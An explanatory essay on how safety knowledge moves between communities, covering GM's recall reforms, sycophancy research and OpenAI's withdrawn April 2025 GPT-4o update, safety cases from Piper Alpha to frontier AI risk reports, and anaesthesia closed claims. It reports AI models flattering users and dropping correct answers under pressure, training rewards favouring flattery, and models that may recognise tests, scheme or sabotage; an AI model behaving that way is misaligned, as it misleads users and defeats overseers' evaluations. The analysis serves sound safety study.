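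At a June 2014 hearing, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the chairman, Tim Murphy, said Valukas had not established whether GM's lawyers deliberately withheld facts during discovery in earlier cases. If they did, discovery is a less reliable way to get information from a company than Melton's case suggests.

GM dismissed 15 employees, including several lawyers, and hired 35 more safety investigators. It created the post of vice president for global vehicle safety, with a senior lawyer as adviser, and started a programme to encourage staff to report hazards. It also required the general counsel to review every case involving a death or serious injury before settlement or trial, and to look for unresolved engineering questions. This review is the most relevant change because it makes one person responsible for telling engineers what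 lawyers learn from claims.

GM recalled more than 30 million vehicles in 2014, according to Michigan Public (2015). That shows the company had become more willing to recall cars, though much of the total was a backlog of old models. A better test of the new procedures would be how long GM takes to issue a recall after the first claim about a new defect. At the Senate hearing, Richard Blumenthal asked Millikin whether he would recommend unsealing the old settlements. Millikin refused, saying the responsible government agencies already had them.

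## Sycophancy research and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy and had published measurements of it since 2022. Alignment researchers and the product teams that build AI assistants work in the same field and often for the same employer, so they should find it easier to share knowledge than the engineers and lawyers at General Motors, who each knew something the other needed.

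### How training on approval can reward flattery

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answer people will choose. Finally, they train the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly.

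Suppose a user asks about a plan to put their savings into a café. One answer praises the plan, and the other points out that the rent exceeds the likely takings. People who cannot check the figures may prefer the praise. If people choose the agreeable answer only 56 times out of 100 when everything else is equal, a preference model trained on their choices will score it slightly higher, and an assistant trained purely to maximise the score would give it every time. In practice the score also depends on other qualities, including truthfulness, so the effect is weaker.

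### Measurements before 2025

Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published an early test of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In each question, an invented user describes their background and opinions, then asks the model to choose from a set of answers. The questions came from a survey of philosophers, a survey of language researchers and a political quiz by the Pew Research Center, according to *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). The score is the share of answers that match the user's opinion. With two options, a model that ignored the user would match about half the time.

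Later papers give different accounts of the results. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) says that human feedback training increased sycophancy in Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) says Perez's group found that large pretrained models already agreed with users and that the training neither increased nor removed this tendency.

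In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, two each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one from Meta, on more realistic tasks. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution when users said they liked it or had written it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with Meta's Llama 2 the most affected and OpenAI's GPT-4 the least. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, though they could name the right poet when asked.

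To test whether human preferences were responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data with 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people had preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

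They then wrote answers to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 rated a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction included an explanation, the preference model usually rated the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

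### A dispute over the cause

Sharma and colleagues noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed this up with three small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. On the 2022 opinion test, the models agreed with the user this often:

| Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
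|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) similarly found that people only slightly preferred validating answers, and often when agreement was appropriate.

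Yao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They tested 13 model versions from five families and distinguished two behaviours. Every pretrained model already gave weight to a claim in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Pretrained models largely kept their answers when a user merely objected, but every version with later training gave up its answers more often.

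These studies weaken the theory that human approval is the main source of sycophancy in general, but they provide less evidence about the GPT-4o update. The models that Yang and colleagues tested had at most eight billion parameters, and their developers did not train them on ratings from ChatGPT's users. Sycophancy learned in pretraining also cannot easily explain why one version of GPT-4o was noticeably more sycophantic than the one before.

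### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. It said in the first that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and explained in the second how it had done so.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combined several reward signals that rated answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

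Some invented scores show how this could happen. The primary signal prefers a candid answer, and users' ratings prefer a flattering one.

| Answer | Primary signal | Users' ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

At 20%, training still favours the candid answer, but it would favour flattery if a second change reduced the primary signal's influence by the same amount. A team that tested each change separately would see no problem.

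Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users received the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

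OpenAI therefore had to choose between good figures and a few experts' unease. It chose the figures, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company said the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

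OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. The changes were sensible, but neither account gave outsiders a way to check whether OpenAI had made them.

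### Why sycophancy was not a condition of release

The 2022 and 2023 papers were public, and OpenAI had given Sharma and colleagues access and credits to test its models. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The company also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made their work part of the release process.

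A meaning barrier played a smaller part. OpenAI's staff knew what sycophancy was, but the testers who noticed a problem described it as a matter of tone and style. Like the label "customer convenience" at General Motors, that description put the problem in a category that could not stop a release.

The main barrier was incentive. Users liked the new version, and OpenAI had no test result to weigh against their approval. The A/B tests were also a poor check on the training, because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for the user.

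OpenAI changed its release process about 19 months after Sharma and colleagues published their paper, and more than two years after the 2022 test. The change came quickly compared with the years General Motors took to recall its cars, but AI companies also release products much faster. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year.

### Would the published tests have caught it?

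OpenAI could argue that the research did not fit its problem. The 2022 test uses multiple-choice questions about opinions on politics and philosophy, so it does not directly measure whether a model encourages an angry user to act on impulse. Some models also score above 90% on it, which makes a further increase hard to detect. The 2023 tests of factual answers might also have missed the change, since a model can answer accurately while flattering the user.

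Most of these tests also give the model no information about the user, whereas ChatGPT can draw on its memory of a user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) measured the effect of such information by asking people to rate how closely a model's political explanations reflected their own views. Models were often more sycophantic when they had more information about the user. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Cheng and colleagues published a test of emotional validation in advice only after the update.

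However, one of the 2023 tests came close to measuring the problem. It checked whether an assistant praised a poem more when the user claimed to have written it, and a model that had become generally more flattering would probably have scored worse. Even an ambiguous result might have helped the expert testers, who had only their impressions to weigh against the A/B test results. The lack of a perfect test was also a weak reason not to test for sycophancy, especially since OpenAI said within a week of the release that it was adding such tests. The company could settle much of this question by running the 2023 poem test on the withdrawn version and its predecessor and publishing both scores.

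### The lawsuits

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it took care. They alleged that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. The same day, OpenAI published a post listing safeguards it hoped to improve, including its content blocking and users' access to emergency services.

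Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so the withdrawn version did not contribute to his death. His case and many later ones concern how ChatGPT behaved over a longer period. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) explains that the family of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, blames the original move to GPT-4o. Their suit was one of seven filed on 6 November 2025 alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic. If the plaintiffs can prove this, OpenAI had a specific warning before May 2024, almost a year before the update.

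A San Francisco judge ordered the California cases to proceed together in early 2026. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. By 1 December 2026 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

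A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. The families argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to put emotional intimacy before safety, and that this is a product defect. A federal court in Florida faced the same question in May 2025, in a case about a 14-year-old who had used the Character.AI chatbot app. According to Winston & Strawn, the judge let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. Sycophancy is hard to classify this way because each flattering reply expresses an idea, but the tendency to flatter comes from how the company trained the model.

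The families would also have to prove that ChatGPT's behaviour caused the harm, which is difficult when a person may have had other troubles. OpenAI disputes responsibility for users' actions in other cases too, including a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued in that suit that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

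State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but also cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged. In 2025, OpenAI instead described a mistake in interpreting feedback. Both explanations fit the added reward signal, since training on users' ratings could make a chatbot more engaging whether or not anyone intended to manipulate people. Internal documents obtained through discovery may show which explanation is more accurate.

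The lawsuits may also make companies less open, as fear of litigation did at General Motors. OpenAI's admission that it had released the update without testing for sycophancy helped other developers learn from the mistake, but lawyers might advise the next company in the same position to publish less.

### Tests in 2026

Researchers now measure several forms of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues used three tests, including the advice test by Cheng and colleagues. In that test, another model checks whether each answer validates the user's emotions, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. One part uses 1,591 pairs of posts about personal quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each pair tells the story from both sides, so a model that clears both narrators of blame is siding with whoever is asking.

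The third test, SycEval, challenges a correct answer with four increasingly elaborate objections, the last including a citation, and counts how often the model switches to a wrong answer. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examined how a smaller change in wording, adding a tag question like the one in its title, affects sycophancy in 106 models.

In training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI also graded replies for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward signal. It reported in the model's system card, the safety report published with it, that sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users than with the latest GPT-4o, and 75% less common among paying users. This suggests a substantial improvement, though the measurements were preliminary and OpenAI did the grading itself.

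Open models have not clearly improved. The final versions that Yang and colleagues tested still agreed with the user on 92% to 94% of the opinion questions. On SycEval, these versions switched from right to wrong answers at rates of 43% to 68%.

A falling rate of changed answers can also be misleading, because the rate depends on how confident the model was initially. Suppose a user's wrong suggestion always divides by eight a model's odds of giving the right answer over the suggested one. A model that began at 6 to 1 would end below even and change its answer, while one that began at 96 to 1 would end at 12 to 1 and keep it. Both gave the user's opinion the same weight, but a test that counts changed answers would classify only the first as sycophantic.

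Yao and colleagues therefore measured confidence separately. They found that later training made models more confident, but when a user objected and named a different answer, most of the trained models gave up answers they had been confident in almost as often as answers they had been unsure about.

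## Safety cases, from oil platforms to frontier AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator of a North Sea oil platform must produce one before it can start work. In 2024, AI researchers began to propose safety cases for the most capable models, known as frontier AI, and within about a year two leading developers had written the idea into their policies. The AI field adopted the method without most of the regulation and hazard analysis that supported it in engineering. For example, no regulator asked OpenAI to explain why its April 2025 update was safe before the company released it.

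### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give an untrained person meaningful help in breaking into a water company's computers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could support a claim of this kind. In the paper, help is meaningful if it enables a technical non-expert to perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice.

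The developer can't test this claim directly without attacking a water company, so it tests a substitute claim instead. The table below uses invented numbers. Its substitute claim is about "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The model cannot raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level in attacks on water companies |
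| Argument | The exercises need the same skills as a real attack, so a model that does badly at them would also be little help in an attack |
| Testable claim | A non-expert using the model solves fewer exercises than an apprentice |
| Evidence | Non-experts with the model solved 6 of 40 exercises and apprentices solved 19; outside experts judged the exercises realistic |
| Defeater | An attacker might connect the model to better software tools than the testers did |

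A defeater is a reason why the claim could be false even though the evidence is genuine. If the doubt is about the tools used in a test, the developer could repeat the test with better tools or admit that the doubt remains. Critics can then argue about the tools instead of whether the model is "safe".

A complete safety case would need similar work for every other way the model could cause serious harm, and an argument that the list was complete. Goemans and colleagues left this out of their template because they did not think a complete case was feasible for a frontier model. They also declined to set a numerical limit on risk. A month earlier, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) had sketched one in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, only as an illustration: a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody has a reliable way to convert a result of 6 exercises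 out of 40 into such a probability.

Buhl and colleagues add two requirements. The developer must state the setting in which the argument holds, for example who will have access to the model, and the reader must assume that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. English criminal courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

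### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the British nuclear industry's formal adoption of safety cases to 1965. The oil industry followed after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988. The fire killed 167 people, according to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* traces the first leak to simultaneous maintenance on a pump and its safety valve. The night shift started the pump without knowing that the day shift had removed the valve.

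William Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990. Until then, inspectors had enforced the same regulations on every platform, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) called those regulations rigid. An operator could obey all of them and still miss a hazard specific to its own platform. Cullen wanted each operator to identify its hazards and demonstrate to the authorities that it had controlled them. Regulations requiring this came into force on 31 May 1993. A government answer in Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament, confirms that operators had to assess their risks and show how they would control them.

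On Cullen's recommendation, the government also moved responsibility for safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. The department had been responsible for oil production as well, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. HSE could prevent a platform from operating by refusing to accept its safety case. British regulators expect companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

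It is harder to show that safety cases themselves prevented accidents. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they are effective, though most practitioners believe in them. Major accidents are rare, and offshore operators spent an estimated £1 billion on equipment and management after Piper Alpha, so the effect of safety cases is hard to separate from that of the spending. *Safety Cases*, a paper by safety researchers at the University of York, proposes studying when and how the method meets its users' needs before measuring its overall benefit.

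### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of Nimrod XV230 in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The Nimrod safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and he called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said its writers had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230. The crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod had no part in writing it, and very few knew it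 existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. NASA had similarly treated the return of shuttles with damaged O-rings as evidence of safety. A team that already believes an aircraft is safe will look for documents that confirm it, and a large file of such documents makes everyone else less likely to check.

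Cullen had heard similar complaints several years before the Nimrod fire, during his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Train operators hired consultants to produce their safety cases, mainly to satisfy the regulations, and auditors followed the paperwork without checking what happened on the railway. The problem persists offshore, where safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages and very few of the workers they protect will ever read one, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*.

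Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write short "risk cases" themselves, with help from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. He chose the name to remind writers that they were managing risk and should not assume safety. According to Haddon-Cave's statement of December 2009, the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. Feakins and colleagues report that it later rejected risk cases. Haddon-Cave, the best-known critic of safety cases, still calls them "invaluable" when people use them properly.

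### The route into AI

Engineers were already writing safety cases for self-driving cars and military software by March 2024, when Joshua Clymer and three other AI safety researchers proposed that developers use them to justify decisions about advanced AI. The researchers cited the use of safety cases in six British industries. A developer might argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would not cause one even if it could.

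Also in 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, began a research programme on safety cases. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), the institute argued that testing abilities was enough for existing models because they could not yet cause harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. It expected more capable models to need other arguments, which it planned to sketch before those models existed.

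The institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, shared people and ideas. Marie Buhl was at the Centre when she led the October 2024 paper, and soon afterwards she was writing for the institute. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, she and three colleagues proposed safety cases as a way for developers to carry out their safety frameworks. A framework is a company's general policy for managing severe risks, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their frameworks. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, took its definition of a safety case from the papers by Clymer's and Buhl's groups.

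Safety cases spread faster than hazard analysis did, probably because a research team can write one without reorganising how its company builds products. The researchers also published free drafts, which their colleagues at AI companies already read. Two years is a better estimate of the delay than the more than 30 years between the offshore regulations and the first AI proposals, because developers had little use for a safety case until their models might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and a pilot risk report two years later.

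Safety cases lost some of their original meaning when AI researchers adopted them. The British armed forces are supposed to keep reassessing equipment until they retire it. Yet Feakins and colleagues, who include two safety specialists and a lawyer, describe a 2025 paper that interprets British military standards as requiring only one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". The AI papers may have encouraged this mistake by focusing on the decision to release a model. Buhl and colleagues did mention that some industries start a safety case before development and update it throughout a system's life, so AI researchers had this information even where they made little use of it.

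### From safety cases to risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company substantially changed the policy on 24 February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety once its models reach certain levels of ability. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, and instead commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

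Parts of these reports look much like a safety case. In the first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, might commit sabotage by using its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. It argued from four claims that the risk was "very low but not negligible":

- Experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trained this one gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
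- Tests found no such goals.
- The model was not capable of undermining those tests.
- It had limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace or to carry out long tasks alone.

The reports have a different role from an oil operator's safety case, however.

| | Offshore safety case | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One installation | All the company's publicly released models and some internal ones |
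| Timing | Before operation | Every three to six months, often after release |
| Who judges it | HSE | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| If the argument is inadequate | The operator may not operate | The company decides what to do |

Anthropic invites outside criticism. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage (METR, 2025). For a second review in early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's own staff, and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Even with this access, a reviewer has to take many of the company's answers on trust.

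METR then examined Anthropic's claim that models automating research and development posed very little risk of a catastrophe. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR published the review in May 2026, but Opus 4.6 had been in commercial use since at least February. METR could embarrass Anthropic or persuade it to revise the report, but could not stop it from selling the model. The policy requires a full outside review in only two cases. Either a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, asks for a review.

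The second report, published on 14 August 2026, shows what regular reporting can add. Anthropic disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In February, Anthropic had listed such filters among its safeguards. It has now raised February's risk rating, and has also raised its rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

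The February argument had therefore relied on a safeguard that was partly missing, and an outside reader of the report could not have found the mistake. Unlike the Nimrod's owners, Anthropic found and published the error itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be useful, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he admitted he had been wrong, since the company had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose.

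### Arguing for safety or collecting evidence of risk

Some AI safety researchers prefer risk reports to safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that researchers who have to explain why a model is safe will be worse at noticing that it isn't. This matters more if the company would release the model anyway, because managers will then want the document to make the company look good. Greenblatt proposes that companies collect the strongest evidence on both sides, including security incidents and interviews with employees, and give it to outside experts without a financial interest.

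Greenblatt also answers the objection that developers should have to prove safety, which would make sparse evidence a reason to stop rather than apparent permission to continue. He agrees that the burden of proof belongs on developers, but expects that they would respond with bad safety cases and that these would not be enough to provoke strong action. He would still let a company include a safety case in its risk report for reviewers to criticise.

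Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers are supposed to collect evidence of risk throughout development, so Greenblatt is describing a badly made safety case. They are right about the theory, but experienced engineers wrote the Nimrod's safety case and it was still badly made. On the other hand, a risk report doesn't require anyone to say yes or no. A company could describe its dangers honestly every six months and still accept more risk than the public would.

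### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues' strongest objection is that AI developers begin their safety argument too late. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it confirm only part of this. Many AI safety cases instead rely on tests that did not reveal dangerous behaviour in a finished model. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards first, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk. For example, a developer might remove weapons information from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then add filters.

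Without this work, a developer may also leave out hazards that do not fit its idea of a catastrophe. Clymer's group defined one as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which would exclude most harm from sycophancy. A company has good reason to give the worst outcomes priority, and Anthropic says it manages other harms through separate policies. But at present each developer decides for itself where to draw the line. Goemans and colleagues suggested that developers could use STPA or FMEA to support a claim to have covered all the major risks, so the two sides are closer on this point than the criticism implies.

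Frontier AI also lacks an independent regulator to judge safety cases. Anthropic accepts that, ideally, third parties would decide which arguments are adequate. It attributes its retreat from binding commitments to competition, arguing that if one company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. Oil companies compete too, but HSE's rules applied to all of them, so competition is a better argument for a regulator than against safety cases. A new regulator would need fixed rules as well as safety cases. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to Nancy Leveson's criticism of safety cases, points out that Cullen recommended both. AI has few agreed technical standards on which to base such rules.

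The British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable did not carry over to frontier AI either. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". A company can pass that test without adopting a cheap safeguard if the total benefits of its work are large enough. Under the British rule, it would have to adopt the safeguard or show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

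### Tests that a model may recognise

Unlike a pressure valve, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals. A harmless model always passes the developer's test, and a dangerous one passes 5% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.9), or about 0.6%. But suppose a dangerous model can often recognise the test and behave well, so that it passes 80% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance only from 10% to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.9), or about 8%.

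Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", so its argument about Opus 4.6 included a separate claim that the model could not undermine the assessment. The evidence included the model's unreliability on complex tasks, its limited skill at sabotage in tests, and early attempts to examine its internal workings. Combining several kinds of evidence is a sensible way to answer a defeater, because a model would have to deceive several methods at once. But the claim depends partly on the model's lack of ability, so it becomes weaker as models improve.

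Safety engineers can't easily supply the missing evidence. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used a training method that reduced scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues cite this method as an example and treat it as ordinary risk reduction, like protective equipment in a nuclear plant. But the percentages come from tests, so a developer that used them in a safety case would still have to show that the model had not simply learned to recognise when it was being tested.

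## Institutions that spread safety knowledge in anaesthesia, nuclear power and aviation

A safety case or a risk report sets out what one company knows about its own systems. Other companies can learn from it only if somebody passes it on, and in most of the cases so far nobody was responsible for doing so. Some industries have created bridging institutions, which are bodies, rules or procedures whose functions include passing safety knowledge from one community to another. Three of the best known began in the United States between 1975 and 1985, in anaesthesia, nuclear power and aviation.

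### Anaesthetists in the insurers' files

In April 1982 an American television programme warned that 6,000 people a year would die or suffer brain damage in anaesthesia accidents. Anaesthetists were also paying very high malpractice insurance premiums. An anaesthetist might see only one such accident in a career, too few to learn from. Insurers had records of many such accidents, but they used them to settle claims and not to work out what had gone wrong medically.

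The American Society of Anesthesiologists began its Closed Claims Project in 1985 to study malpractice claims against anaesthetists. A claim is closed once it has been paid, defeated in court or dropped. Volunteer anaesthetists visit insurers' offices to read the files, which may include medical records, witness statements, expert opinions and the amount paid. For each claim, the volunteer fills in a standard form on the injury, its cause and whether better monitoring would have prevented it. Researchers then look for patterns across the forms, which omit the names of patients and doctors.

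Because the lawsuits are over, the reviewers' notes are unlikely to affect their outcome. Confidential settlements kept families' lawyers from learning about the Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch, but such settlements were less of an obstacle here because the insurers opened the files themselves. They had good reason to, since fewer injuries would mean fewer payments.

The files revealed that the biggest problem was breathing. General anaesthesia often stops patients from breathing for themselves, so the anaesthetist passes a tube into the windpipe and a machine pumps air through it. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990), by Robert Caplan and colleagues, found that 522 of the project's first 1,541 claims, or 34%, involved breathing. In 85% of those, the patient died or suffered brain damage, and the median payment was $200,000. Three causes accounted for about three-quarters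 of the breathing claims:

- The patient got too little air (196 claims).
- The tube was in the gullet instead of the windpipe (94 claims).
- The anaesthetist had difficulty inserting the tube (87 claims).

The reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the breathing injuries. They had two devices in mind: a pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and measures the oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the air coming back up the tube. If the tube is in the gullet, the carbon dioxide reading drops to almost nothing within a few breaths, but blood oxygen may take minutes to fall.

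An earlier review of 1,175 claims found that additional monitors could have prevented about a third of the injuries, and that those injuries cost eleven times as much as the others, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *ASA Closed Claims Study Tallies 8 Publications*. This gave insurers a financial reason to want the monitors in every operating theatre.

The Society required a pulse oximeter for every anaesthetic from 1990, and a carbon dioxide check of the tube's position from 1991. These requirements cannot be credited entirely to the project, because the Society had already encouraged both in its first monitoring standards in 1986, before these studies appeared.

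### How much did the monitors help?

According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2001), breathing problems fell from 36% of claims in the 1970s to 14% in the 1990s, mostly because there were almost no more claims about breathing tubes left unnoticed in the gullet or patients getting too little air. The shares for heart problems and faulty equipment hardly changed. OpenAnesthesia's *Closed claims* reports that deaths and permanent brain injuries fell from 42% of claims in the 1980s to 32% in the 1990s.

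A falling share of breathing claims does not prove that fewer patients came to harm, because the project has no data on how many anaesthetics doctors gave. If breathing claims had stayed at 36 a year while all other claims rose from 64 to 221, the share would also have fallen from 36% to 14%. Other claims might have risen because lawyers started suing over milder injuries. OpenAnesthesia considers this unlikely because malpractice premiums fell between 1985 and 2005, which suggests that insurers were paying out less.

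It is less certain that the monitors caused the improvement. According to OpenAnesthesia's summary, the fall in brain injuries did not directly track the use of either device. Breathing problems caused fewer of these injuries once anaesthetists had the monitors, but heart problems caused more. Safer drugs may also have helped.

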